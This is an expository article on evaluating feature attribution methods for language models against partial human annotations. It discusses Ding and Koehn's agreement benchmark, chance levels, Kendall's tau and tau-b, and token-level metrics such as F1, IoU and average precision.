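In one Penn Treebank case, the text before a plural verb ends with "Canada's restrictions on exports of Pacific salmon and herring". The case has two cues, "restrictions" and "exports", and twelve attractors. The verb agrees with "restrictions", but a ranking with "exports" first and "restrictions" last still passes, because one cue ranks above every attractor. The annotation doesn't determine the order of any two tokens, since either cue may be the one that ranks above the attractors.

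Ding and Koehn found a real case of this kind. After "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three attribution methods scored "recovery" highest among the cues. The model may have relied on the wrong noun, or the methods may all have erred in the same way. The pass rule cannot distinguish between these possibilities and penalises neither.

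Models differ in which cue they use. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) studied biographies with two to six words that reveal the person's gender. When predicting a later pronoun, BERT relied most on the first such word and GPT-2 on the last. An attribution that mixed up these two patterns could pass Ding and Koehn's test for both models. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by using 4,276 examples in which a single cue word determines the correct form.

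### The chance level

Suppose a method orders all the tokens at random. Words outside the two sets cannot affect the result, so only the cues and attractors matter. Each of them is equally likely to come out highest, and for a correct prediction the method passes if that word is a cue:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{|C|}{|C| + |A|}$$

For an incorrect prediction, $|A|$ replaces $|C|$ in the numerator. The consultant example has a chance level of 1/2. In the Canadian exports example, the chance level is 2/14 (0.14) when the model is right and 12/14 (0.86) when it is wrong. Under the stronger requirement, a random order has a 1 in 91 chance of passing that example.

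Averaged over the Penn Treebank cases, chance is 0.546 for correct predictions and 0.454 for incorrect ones. The level for all cases together depends on how often the model is right. Ding and Koehn's Transformer was right in 91.9% of them, which gives roughly

$$0.919 \times 0.546 + 0.081 \times 0.454 = 0.54$$

if the cases it got right and wrong have similar mixes of cues and attractors.

Besides random order, a method should beat a rule that always picks the mention nearest the pronoun, since it might simply favour recent words. From CoNLL-2012, Ding and Koehn kept only texts whose nearest mention before the pronoun is an attractor, so this rule fails every case where the model is right and passes every case where the model is wrong. A high pass rate on wrong predictions is therefore weak evidence unless the method also does well on correct ones. SmoothGrad did so with the Transformer,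 passing 95.1% of cases with correct predictions and 97.1% of those with wrong ones.

### Pass rates

Ding and Koehn tested an LSTM, a QRNN (a relative of the LSTM that processes much of a text in parallel) and a Transformer, all of which they had trained on Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of cases passed, with the combined chance level calculated as above.

| Model and method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL-2012 | Winobias |
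|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.53–0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
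| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

On the Penn Treebank, the plain gradient for the Transformer passed 0.551 of the 1,448 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance at that sample size. SmoothGrad reached 0.842 and Integrated Gradients 0.734. Ding and Koehn write that both methods consistently beat the plain gradient, but in their results for the QRNN on CoNLL-2012, SmoothGrad fell to chance while the plain gradient reached 0.669.

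Some scores are well below chance. An attribution with no information about the nouns would pass about half the Syneval cases, but the plain gradient for the LSTM had a pass rate of 0.304. The gradient does carry information about the nouns, but mostly ranks them in reverse order. Each of these cases has one cue and one attractor, so flipping the sign of every score would raise the pass rate to about 0.70.

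The Transformer's best score was higher than the other two models' best scores on every test set except Syneval, where the LSTM with SmoothGrad did better. Its lead was largest on CoNLL-2012, whose texts can run to hundreds of words. The three models predicted gender about equally well there, so differences in predictive ability probably do not explain the gap. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through the many steps of a recurrent network, while a Transformer's attention connects distant words directly.

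All these pass rates use the product of gradient and embedding. Using the length of the gradient vector instead lowered SmoothGrad's pass rate for the Transformer on the Penn Treebank from 0.842 to 0.592, but raised the plain gradient's pass rate for the LSTM from 0.452 to 0.683. No method in the table is best in every case, and other studies also differ on which one to prefer.

### Two consistency tests

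To measure faithfulness, Ding and Koehn checked whether an attribution stayed stable under changes that should not alter how the model decides. In the first test, they replaced words in the input but kept the genders and grammar the same, so the scores should keep roughly the same pattern. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because". They ran this test only on the two template sets, where such substitutions are easy to make.

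The second test compared the original network's attributions with those of a smaller network trained to imitate its outputs (a process called distillation), using the same text for both. The LSTM went from three layers to two, the QRNN from four to three and the Transformer from sixteen to four.

Both tests use Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. It covers every word in the text, not only the cues and attractors. These are the average correlations for the attributions that explain the expected label:

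| Model and method | Changed nouns: Syneval | Changed nouns: Winobias | Smaller model: Penn Treebank | Smaller model: Syneval | Smaller model: CoNLL-2012 | Smaller model: Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.190 | 0.071 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
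| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.104 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.310 |

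SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the Transformer in every column. The LSTM results show why pass rates shouldn't be relied on alone. SmoothGrad ordered the two nouns correctly in 98.4% of the LSTM's Winobias cases, but its scores for the original and distilled networks had a correlation of only 0.071.

A low correlation in the second test is hard to interpret, however, because two networks can produce similar outputs in different ways, and a faithful method should then produce different attributions. The assumption that the distilled network works like the original is weakest for the Transformer, which lost 61% of its parameters. The Transformer still had the highest correlations, so a mismatch between the networks is unlikely to explain SmoothGrad's success there, though it could explain some of the failures.

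Distillation also changed the pass rates. On Syneval, the pass rate of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.797 to 0.981 when the QRNN was distilled into a model with one fewer layer. Ding and Koehn built smaller Transformers of various shapes to look for a pattern in such changes and found only noisy trends. They recommend testing an attribution method on the exact model that a researcher wants to explain.

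### Words outside the two sets

Ding and Koehn acknowledge that their plausibility test ignores every word that is neither a cue nor an attractor. They consider this unavoidable because the annotations they started from concern only one kind of agreement. To compensate, they combine the pass rate with the consistency tests, which cover all the words.

A consistency test can expose a method that orders two nouns correctly but gives erratic scores to the rest of the sentence, as with the LSTM. But it compares a method's output only with more output from the same method, so it provides no reference order for the fourteen open pairs in the consultant example. A method that scored words purely by position would get perfect correlations in both tests without using the text or the model.

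### Tests on larger models

Ding and Koehn released their data, scripts and fine-tuned models, so others can repeat the tests. The results date from 2021, and the largest of the three main models, the Transformer, has 247 million parameters. Later researchers have run similar tests on models about ten times as large, usually without a probe.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model predicted one word instead of another. For agreement, one can take the attribution of the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is". Reasons that favour both words equally, such as the need for a verb, then cancel out. This can replace the probe because a language model usually computes each word's score by multiplying its final internal state $h$ by a vector for that word. The difference is

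$$h \cdot u_{\text{are}} - h \cdot u_{\text{is}} = h \cdot (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$$

which is also a linear readout of $h$, but with the model's own weights instead of newly trained ones. Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Contrastive attributions generally agreed better with the words that determine the correct form. Ordinary attributions did not always beat random scores.

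Even a reference based on grammar can contain errors that make a method look much worse than it is. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used an agreement test to evaluate ALTI-Logit, their method for tracing a prediction back through a Transformer's layers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, found that the reference used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. After they corrected this, ALTI-Logit's score on the smallest GPT-2, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct token, rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

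Arras and colleagues then built a test from nearly 29,000 Wikipedia sentences with at least one attractor between subject and verb. They counted how often one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, random scores succeeded 24% of the time, and scores based on the size of the plain gradient succeeded 28% of the time. AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also passes credit through the attention weights, reached 89%, compared with 61% for ALTI-Logit. For GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, ALTI-Logit did better, with 89% to AttnLRP's 78%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changed between model families.

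They left out SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, partly because both have settings that a user cannot tune without knowing the right answer. Their results therefore don't test SmoothGrad's lead on Ding and Koehn's Transformer.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses 1,200 agreement prompts with attractors on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but it examines their internal structure and does not score attribution methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the difference between two possible outputs to study language models' failures on realistic tasks, where grammar rarely determines which words should count as cues.

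## Why a partial annotation does not give a full ranking

Ding and Koehn's benchmark ranks only a few nouns and leaves the other words unranked. That is enough for their pass rule, but not for rank correlation, which Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used to compare attribution methods in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They left the benchmark out because the human annotations did not cover every token, and therefore "we cannot turn them into a ranking". The same objection applies to nearly every dataset of human rationales.

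### Kendall's tau

Neely and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items one pair at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item first, and discordant if they put different items first. For $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ of them are concordant and $D$ discordant, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, when there are no ties, tau is twice the share of concordant pairs, minus 1. A tau of 0.5 therefore means the two rankings order 75% of the pairs alike.

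The attribution for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" ranks "superb" first, "but" second and "acting" third. If a second method swapped "but" and "acting" and kept the rest, the two methods would disagree about one of the 36 pairs, and tau would be $(35 - 1)/36 = 0.94$. Swapping the two lowest tokens, "The" and the first "is", would lower tau by the same amount. Tau gives every pair the same weight, although hardly anyone reading a heatmap cares about the order of two pale words.

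### Five methods, two models and five datasets

Jain and Wallace argued against attention as an explanation partly because attention weights correlated weakly with the rankings from established methods. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. Neely and colleagues questioned this reasoning, which works only if the established methods are a sound standard, by checking whether those methods agree with one another.

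They used LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations on an input with its activations on a reference input. They also used Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of SHAP that build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The models were DistilBERT, which is a small Transformer, and a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They used the BiLSTM's attention weights directly. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to trace them back to the input tokens.

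Of the five datasets, SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of texts for entailment, and the fifth contains pairs of Quora questions that may be duplicates. Neely and colleagues trained each model three times per dataset, explained 500 test examples each time, and averaged tau. For some of the comparisons, the table gives the lowest and highest of the five dataset averages.

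| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45–0.60 | 0.58–0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00–0.15 | 0.17–0.59 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13–0.27 | 0.04–0.22 |

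On DistilBERT, only methods that share an implementation agreed even moderately. All other pairs of methods had average correlations between 0.003 and 0.286. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP barely correlated, although both approximate the same quantity. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the study, reports an average correlation between methods other than attention of 0.11 for DistilBERT and 0.43 for the BiLSTM. This means that two methods ordered about 55% of token pairs the same way on DistilBERT and 71% on the BiLSTM, compared with 50% for random rankings. The two models were about equally accurate on the film reviews, so a difference in quality probably does not explain the gap on that dataset.

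Individual values also vary widely around the averages. For LIME and DeepLIFT on the Quora questions, the mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.16. Random orderings of a 21-token text would give a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, so the two methods look unrelated on this measure.

### Similar heatmaps with a tau of 0.01

An example in the 2022 paper suggests that the low agreement between attribution methods is partly due to the measure, tau. For one SST-2 sentence, the DistilBERT heatmaps look similar at first glance, and every method except Integrated Gradients highlights "technically", but the average tau across the methods is 0.01.

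Two methods can agree on the most important words and still have a low Kendall's tau, because most pairs in a text of ordinary length consist of two words that neither method considers important. Suppose they agree on the top word of a 21-token text and rank the other twenty at random. The top word is in 20 of the 210 pairs, so the expected tau is $20/210 \approx 0.10$. If they agree on the top four words and their order, and rank the rest at random, they agree on the 74 pairs that include any of those four, and the expected tau is 0.35.

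Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking to compare others against using tau. A ranking of tokens captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. Several may also be equally plausible, because people can usually pick out the few strongly positive or negative words in a review but may have no idea how to rank the rest. Ranking is harder for pairs of texts, where two words may together produce a contradiction and it is unclear which matters more. In the workshop version, they suggest that this is why collections of rationales normally use binary labels or free text.

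They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods and have people check explanations for the use at hand. The advice against rank correlation seems well supported. But having people check explanations makes human judgement the reference again, and a rationale dataset records that judgement in advance. This raises the question of how much of a ranking such a dataset contains.

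### How many pairs the marks settle

Unlike a full ranking, a partial order can leave some pairs unranked, but it must be consistent, so if $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $a$ ranks above $c$. Even if the annotator of the review considered all nine words and rejected the seven unmarked ones, the marks imply only that "acting" and "superb" each rank above the other seven. They don't rank "acting" against "superb", or the seven unmarked words against each other.

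*A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) calls this kind of partial order a bucket order: the items fall into ordered groups, with ties inside each group. The review has a bucket of two tokens above a bucket of seven. In general, if a person marks $m$ of $n$ tokens and rejects the rest, the number of comparable pairs is

$$m(n-m) \quad \text{out of} \quad \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

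because each marked token pairs with each rejected one. A full ranking is compatible with the marks if all the marked tokens come first, in any order, followed by the rejected ones in any order. That leaves

$$m!\,(n-m)!$$

full rankings. For the review, the marks settle $2 \times 7 = 14$ of the 36 pairs and allow $2! \times 7! = 10{,}080$ rankings. In some of these "The" is the third most important word, and in others it comes last.

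*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) reports that texts in the e-SNLI validation and test data have 21 tokens on average, of which people highlighted 4. In a text with those numbers, the highlights order $4 \times 17 = 68$ of the 210 token pairs, or 32%, and about 8.5 quadrillion rankings are consistent with them. The exact averages depend on how one counts tokens. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) gives 20.27 tokens with 4.01 marked, while *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) gives 27.4 with 5.3 marked. With either set of averages, the share of ordered pairs stays close to a third.

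Marking more tokens increases the number of pairs the annotation orders, $m(n-m)$, only until people have marked half the tokens. Even then, the annotation orders only $n/(2(n-1))$ of all pairs, which is slightly more than half unless the text is very short. An annotation with two levels therefore cannot come close to a full ranking.

### The range of tau for one attribution

The attribution in the running example correctly orders 13 of the 14 pairs whose order the marks determine. It ranks "superb" above all seven rejected tokens and "acting" above six of them. Its only error is ranking "but" above "acting".

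To compute tau, someone has to complete the reference by ordering the other 22 pairs. If the completed ranking orders them all as the attribution does, then $C = 35$, $D = 1$ and tau is 0.94. If it orders them all the opposite way, then $C = 13$, $D = 23$ and tau is −0.28. Both completions are consistent with the annotation, so the same attribution can look almost perfect or worse than random depending on how those 22 pairs are ordered.

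The range is wider if the annotator didn't consider every blank word.

| What the seven blanks mean | Comparable pairs | Possible full rankings | Range of tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator rejected all seven | 14 | 10,080 | −0.28 to 0.94 |
| The annotator rejected "thin" and did not consider the other six | 2 | 120,960 | −0.83 to 1 |
| The annotator considered none of them | 0 | 362,880 | −1 to 1 |

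*Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) describes two distances that use the ends of such a range. The nearest-neighbour distance counts discordant pairs under the most favourable completion, which gives 1 for the first row of the table. The Hausdorff distance, when one of the two orders is complete, uses the least favourable completion, which gives 23. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) instead averages over all completions, which gives 12 discordant pairs, or a tau of 0.33. As that paper points out, averaging gives an incomplete order a positive distance even from itself. It can also take a lot of computation, because even counting the completions of an arbitrary partial order is computationally hard. For two buckets, the factorials above give the count directly.

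A more cautious approach is to draw a conclusion only if it holds for every completion. *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data* (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2025) does this for Spearman's footrule, the sum of the absolute differences between each item's two ranks. Under its test, two variables count as related only if every way of filling in the missing values gives a significant result. In simulations, the test typically had good power when less than 15% of the items lacked a value. In the review, none of the nine tokens has a rank of its own, because the two marked tokens are tied with each other and so are the seven unmarked ones. A range from −0.28 to 0.94 would not even establish that the attribution and the annotator are positively related.

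The range in the first row of the table is 1.22 wide, and it would be that wide for any attribution that gives nine different scores, because the same 22 pairs are open for all of them. Only the number of settled pairs that the attribution gets right moves the range up or down. The completed rankings therefore add only uncertainty to the "13 of 14" result.

### Filling the gaps

Researchers who still want a single correlation can choose from several common repairs. The figures below are all for the same attribution and the same two marks, with the seven blanks treated as rejected. The last column gives the best result a method can get if it never gives two tokens the same score.

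| Treatment of the 22 tied pairs | This attribution | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier words first | 0.17 | 1 |
| Later words first | 0.50 | 1 |
| Random order, averaged over many draws | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Tau-b | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Spearman's correlation with average ranks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Tied pairs left out | 0.86 | 1 |

Every row depends on assigning zeros to unjudged tokens, which treats them as if annotators had rejected them. This is reasonable when annotators looked for all the evidence, as in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Otherwise, it adds judgements that annotators never made, possibly including the rejection of "but".

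The effect is worse in the agreement tests. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the labels support only one comparison, "consultant" above "parents". Giving "consultant" a 1 and every other word a 0 produces five comparable pairs, four of which the labels don't support, including "consultant" above "loves". Also giving "parents" a −1, because it is evidence against the singular, produces nine pairs, eight of them unsupported, including "the" above "parents".

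Sorting software often breaks ties by position without saying so, by keeping tied items in their original order. If tied words are ranked with earlier words first, the attribution's tau is 0.17. A method that gives earlier words higher scores, regardless of the text or the model, gets a tau of 0.28 because it matches all 22 invented comparisons, though it gets only 1 of the 14 real ones right.

Mihaila instead uses the same rule to break ties between attribution scores when selecting a fixed number of words to highlight. This does less damage because it only affects words at the cut-off, and it makes the results reproducible. It still slightly favours methods whose important tied words happen to come early in the text.

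**Breaking ties at random** does not favour any position, but a single draw is noisy. For the review, the result has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.19 across draws. Kamp and colleagues broke ties in human scores this way and list it among their limitations as a source of variability. Over hundreds of texts, the noise mostly averages out.

Averaging does not remove the low ceiling. Each tied pair is concordant half the time, so it contributes nothing to the mean but still counts in the denominator. For a text with e-SNLI's average numbers, an attribution that ordered every comparable pair correctly would have an expected tau of $68/210 = 0.32$. This is the highest expected score possible for such a text, but someone used to reading correlations would call it weak agreement.

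**Tau-b.** This version of tau corrects for ties, and statistical software commonly offers it. In the notation of Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

where $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores and $T_m$ the number tied only in the method's scores. The attribution has no ties, so its tau-b is $12/\sqrt{36 \times 14} = 0.53$. With all 14 pairs correct it would be 0.62, and no attribution with nine different scores can do better. Giving tied tokens their average rank and using Spearman's correlation has the same drawback, with a ceiling of 0.72.

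The ceiling does not affect comparisons within one text between attributions without ties, because tau-b ranks them by the number of comparable pairs they order correctly. Scores from different texts are harder to compare, because the ceiling for a method without ties is the square root of the share of comparable pairs, which varies. For a 21-token text, it is 0.31 with one mark and 0.57 with four. For a film review of ERASER's average length, it is about 0.37 with the original density of marks and 0.56 with the exhaustive density. A method's score could therefore rise from the original version to the exhaustive one even if the method were no better.

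Tau-b is also higher for attribution methods that produce ties. Suppose LIME, limited to two words, gave "superb" and "acting" different positive scores and everything else zero. Its tau-b would be 0.97. A method that ordered the same 14 pairs correctly but also gave the remaining words distinct scores would get 0.62.

Deutsch and colleagues studied ties in the scoring of machine translations and showed that the choice of tau variant can change which scorer ranks higher. In their example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer reproduces the ties but swaps the last two translations, while another puts all six in strictly increasing order. The second scorer has the higher plain tau, 0.60 to 0.47, but the first has the higher tau-b, 0.78 to 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a success, which gives the first scorer 0.93 and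 the second 0.60.

That proposal makes sense for their data, where most tied translations contain no errors, so a tie reflects a judgment that the translations are equally good. It does not carry over to rationales. The annotator judged neither "thin" nor "The" worth marking but did not judge them equally unimportant, so an attribution should not lose credit for ranking one above the other. Under the proposed measure, the attribution in the running example would score 0.36 out of a possible 0.39.

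Tau-b is also undefined when all the scores on either side are equal, as they are for a text without marks, and researchers usually drop such cases from the average. A scorer can therefore raise its average by giving equal scores in the difficult cases. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a translation scorer's output to a few coarse values, its average correlation rose by a large margin because many groups of translations had dropped out.

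Tau can also be computed from the judged tokens alone, without inventing an order for the rest. *Testing independence in the presence of missing data* (2026) defines a tau that includes a pair only if both items have values on both variables. That version still divides by the total number of pairs, so the consultant example could score only $\pm 1/15$. Dividing by the number of judged pairs seems more natural, but with one cue and one attractor there is only one such pair, so tau is 1 if the attribution orders it correctly and −1 if it does not. The mean tau over a dataset looks like a correlation but is only a rescaled pass rate, equal to twice the pass rate minus 1. SmoothGrad's pass rate of 0.895 for the Transformer on Syneval would become a mean tau of 0.79.

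Judging more tokens can still leave most pairs unranked. The Canadian exports example has two cues and twelve attractors. Even if every cue should outrank every attractor, the labels rank only 24 of the 91 pairs among those fourteen nouns.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara et al., 2024) makes better use of a similar idea with images. It arranges images in graphs by how many errors each contains relative to a prompt, and computes rank correlations only along paths on which errors accumulate, so two images with different single errors need no order between them. This works because the paths can have several levels. In a text with only marked and rejected tokens, the longest such path has two tokens, so the comparison can again only pass or fail.

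Leaving tokens out can also bias the result. Zeng and colleagues show that dropping items with missing values distorts their statistic except in special cases, such as when values are missing completely at random. Annotators' omissions are not random, because they skip words that look unimportant at a glance and words that repeat evidence they have already marked. A score on only the judged tokens may therefore not describe the rest of the text.

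### Missing judgements, ties and questions without an answer

These repairs treat all open pairs alike, although pairs stay open for different reasons. A pair may be open because nobody judged it, as would be the case if the annotator never considered "but". We could then find out the order by asking the annotator.

In other cases, people judged both tokens, but the form had too few levels to record a difference. The annotator marked both "acting" and "superb" but may well have thought "superb" more important, which a finer scale would capture. Having several annotators also helps a little. With three, as in Kamp and colleagues' data, the share who marked a token can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But even if 21 tokens were spread as evenly as possible over these four levels, 45 of the 210 pairs would still be tied.

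For some pairs of words or phrases, better forms and more patient annotators would make no difference. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* quotes an e-SNLI example in which an adult "holds a stick" in the premise and is "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. The contradiction disappears if either phrase is removed. If annotators were forced to rank one above the other, we would learn little about the text from their answers. Neely and colleagues raise this problem in their question about contradictions, and collecting more annotations would only hide it by making the data look complete.

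Models that are equally accurate on the same data can still rank two inputs differently by importance. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) keeps only the comparisons that hold for all sufficiently good models and leaves the other pairs incomparable. The same rule could apply to annotators who each supply a ranking. The result would always be a consistent partial order, because if every annotator puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, every annotator also puts $a$ above $c$.

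A majority vote may not produce a ranking, even when every annotator supplies a complete one. Suppose three people rank three words as "superb, acting, but", "acting, but, superb" and "but, superb, acting". Two of the three put "superb" above "acting", two put "acting" above "but", and two put "but" above "superb". These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. Requiring unanimity would leave every pair unordered, which fairly reflects what the three jointly believe.

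### When a full ranking is necessary

Kendall's tau in its basic form needs a position for every token, so Neely and colleagues were right that they could not use it with Ding and Koehn's labels. Completing those labels for natural text would have meant inventing most of the reference ranking. Tau would work with data built to have one correct ranking, and they plan to construct artificial examples of that kind.

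But this limitation comes from the choice of tau. Ding and Koehn had already scored attributions on the same labels with their pass rule, and Neely and colleagues could have scored their five methods the same way. That would have measured agreement with an outside reference rather than agreement between methods. The review's annotation can be used in the same way. Its two marks don't order 22 of the pairs, but a metric can use only the other 14, each of which has one marked and one unmarked token.

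## Scoring an attribution against a partial annotation

The usual metrics count every token the annotator left unmarked as rejected. Token F1 and intersection over union also need a cut-off on the attribution scores, and any unmarked token above it counts as an error. Average precision and the area under the ROC curve need no cut-off. A few metrics, mostly from outside NLP, can leave out tokens the annotator didn't judge.

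The worked values below are for the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The attribution ranks "superb" first, "but" second, "acting" third and "thin" fourth. The annotator marked "acting" and "superb".

### Token F1 and intersection over union

An annotation is a set of tokens, so the simplest comparison turns the attribution into a set as well, by keeping only the top-k, the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Call this set $E$ and the set of $m$ marked tokens $M$. Precision $P$ is the share of $E$ that the annotator marked, and recall $R$ is the share of $M$ that $E$ contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

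$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|E\cap M|}{k+m}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either set:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|E\cap M|}{|E\cup M|}$$

The top two tokens, "superb" and "but", include one of the two marked tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.50 and an IoU of 0.33. Adding the third token, "acting", raises F1 to 0.80 and IoU to 0.67. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the score depends partly on the choice of $k$.

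On a single text, F1 and IoU always rank two highlights the same way, because $\mathrm{IoU} = F_1/(2-F_1)$, but their averages over several texts can rank two methods differently. For example, a method with an F1 of 1 on one text and 0 on another has the same mean F1 as a method with 0.5 on both, but the first method's mean IoU is 0.50 and the second's is 0.33.

Neither metric uses the order within the top-$k$, so swapping "superb" and "but" would not change either score. A random choice of $k$ tokens contains $km/n$ marked tokens on average, so its expected F1 is $2km/(n(k+m))$. In the review, this is 0.22 for $k = 2$ and 0.27 for $k = 3$. When $k = m$, the expected F1 is the share of tokens that are marked.

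Human scores give an upper reference point. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote and report a mean F1 of 0.80 for e-SNLI and for the film reviews, and 0.62 for BoolQ. The film-review figure overstates how well the annotators agree. Its precision is 0.69 and its recall 0.99, which is consistent with counting a token only if both annotators marked it. Under that rule, each annotator finds nearly all the majority tokens by construction. Compared directly with each other, the two would have an F1 of roughly 0.69.

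### Matching phrases

Annotators often mark phrases, while attribution methods tend to pick out scattered words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also score spans, or unbroken stretches of highlighted tokens. They count a predicted span as a match if its intersection over union (IoU) with any annotated span exceeds 0.5, then compute precision, recall and F1 from the matches.

When every span is one word long, as in the review, span F1 equals token F1. If the annotator had instead marked the whole phrase "the acting is superb", the top three tokens would have a token F1 of 0.57, because two of them lie inside the phrase. But "acting" and "superb" would be separate one-word spans, each with an IoU of 1/4, so the span F1 would be zero. A match requires an IoU above 0.5, so highlighting "acting is superb" (IoU 3/4) would count, but highlighting only "is superb" (IoU exactly 0.5) would not.

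Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, score spans without a threshold. Precision is the average, over predicted spans, of each span's highest IoU with any annotated span. Recall is the average, over annotated spans, of each span's highest IoU with any predicted span. For the marked phrase, the top three tokens have a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.25, so the F1 is 0.20 instead of zero.

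ferret, a software library for comparing attribution methods, takes the IoU of the two complete token sets and ignores spans, although its code quotes ERASER's definition. For the same highlight it would give 2/5, or 0.40. A published "IoU" score can thus mean any of three calculations, with results from 0 to 0.40 in this small case.

Span scores mostly measure whether a method highlights phrases rather than scattered words, which may matter if people are going to read the highlights. They are weak evidence of how well the method ranks tokens by importance. A method that gives high scores to "acting" and "superb" but a low one to the "is" between them arguably reflects the sentence's meaning better than an annotation that marks all three words.

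### Average precision

Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose $k$. Go down the ranking, stop at each marked token, and note the precision so far. AP is the mean of these values. If $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th marked token from the top,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

In the review, the marked tokens have ranks 1 and 3, so AP is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all texts. Reordering the blanks within a run, or the marked tokens among themselves, doesn't change AP, so AP can be computed without ordering the 22 pairs that the annotation leaves open. However, it counts all seven blanks as wrong answers.

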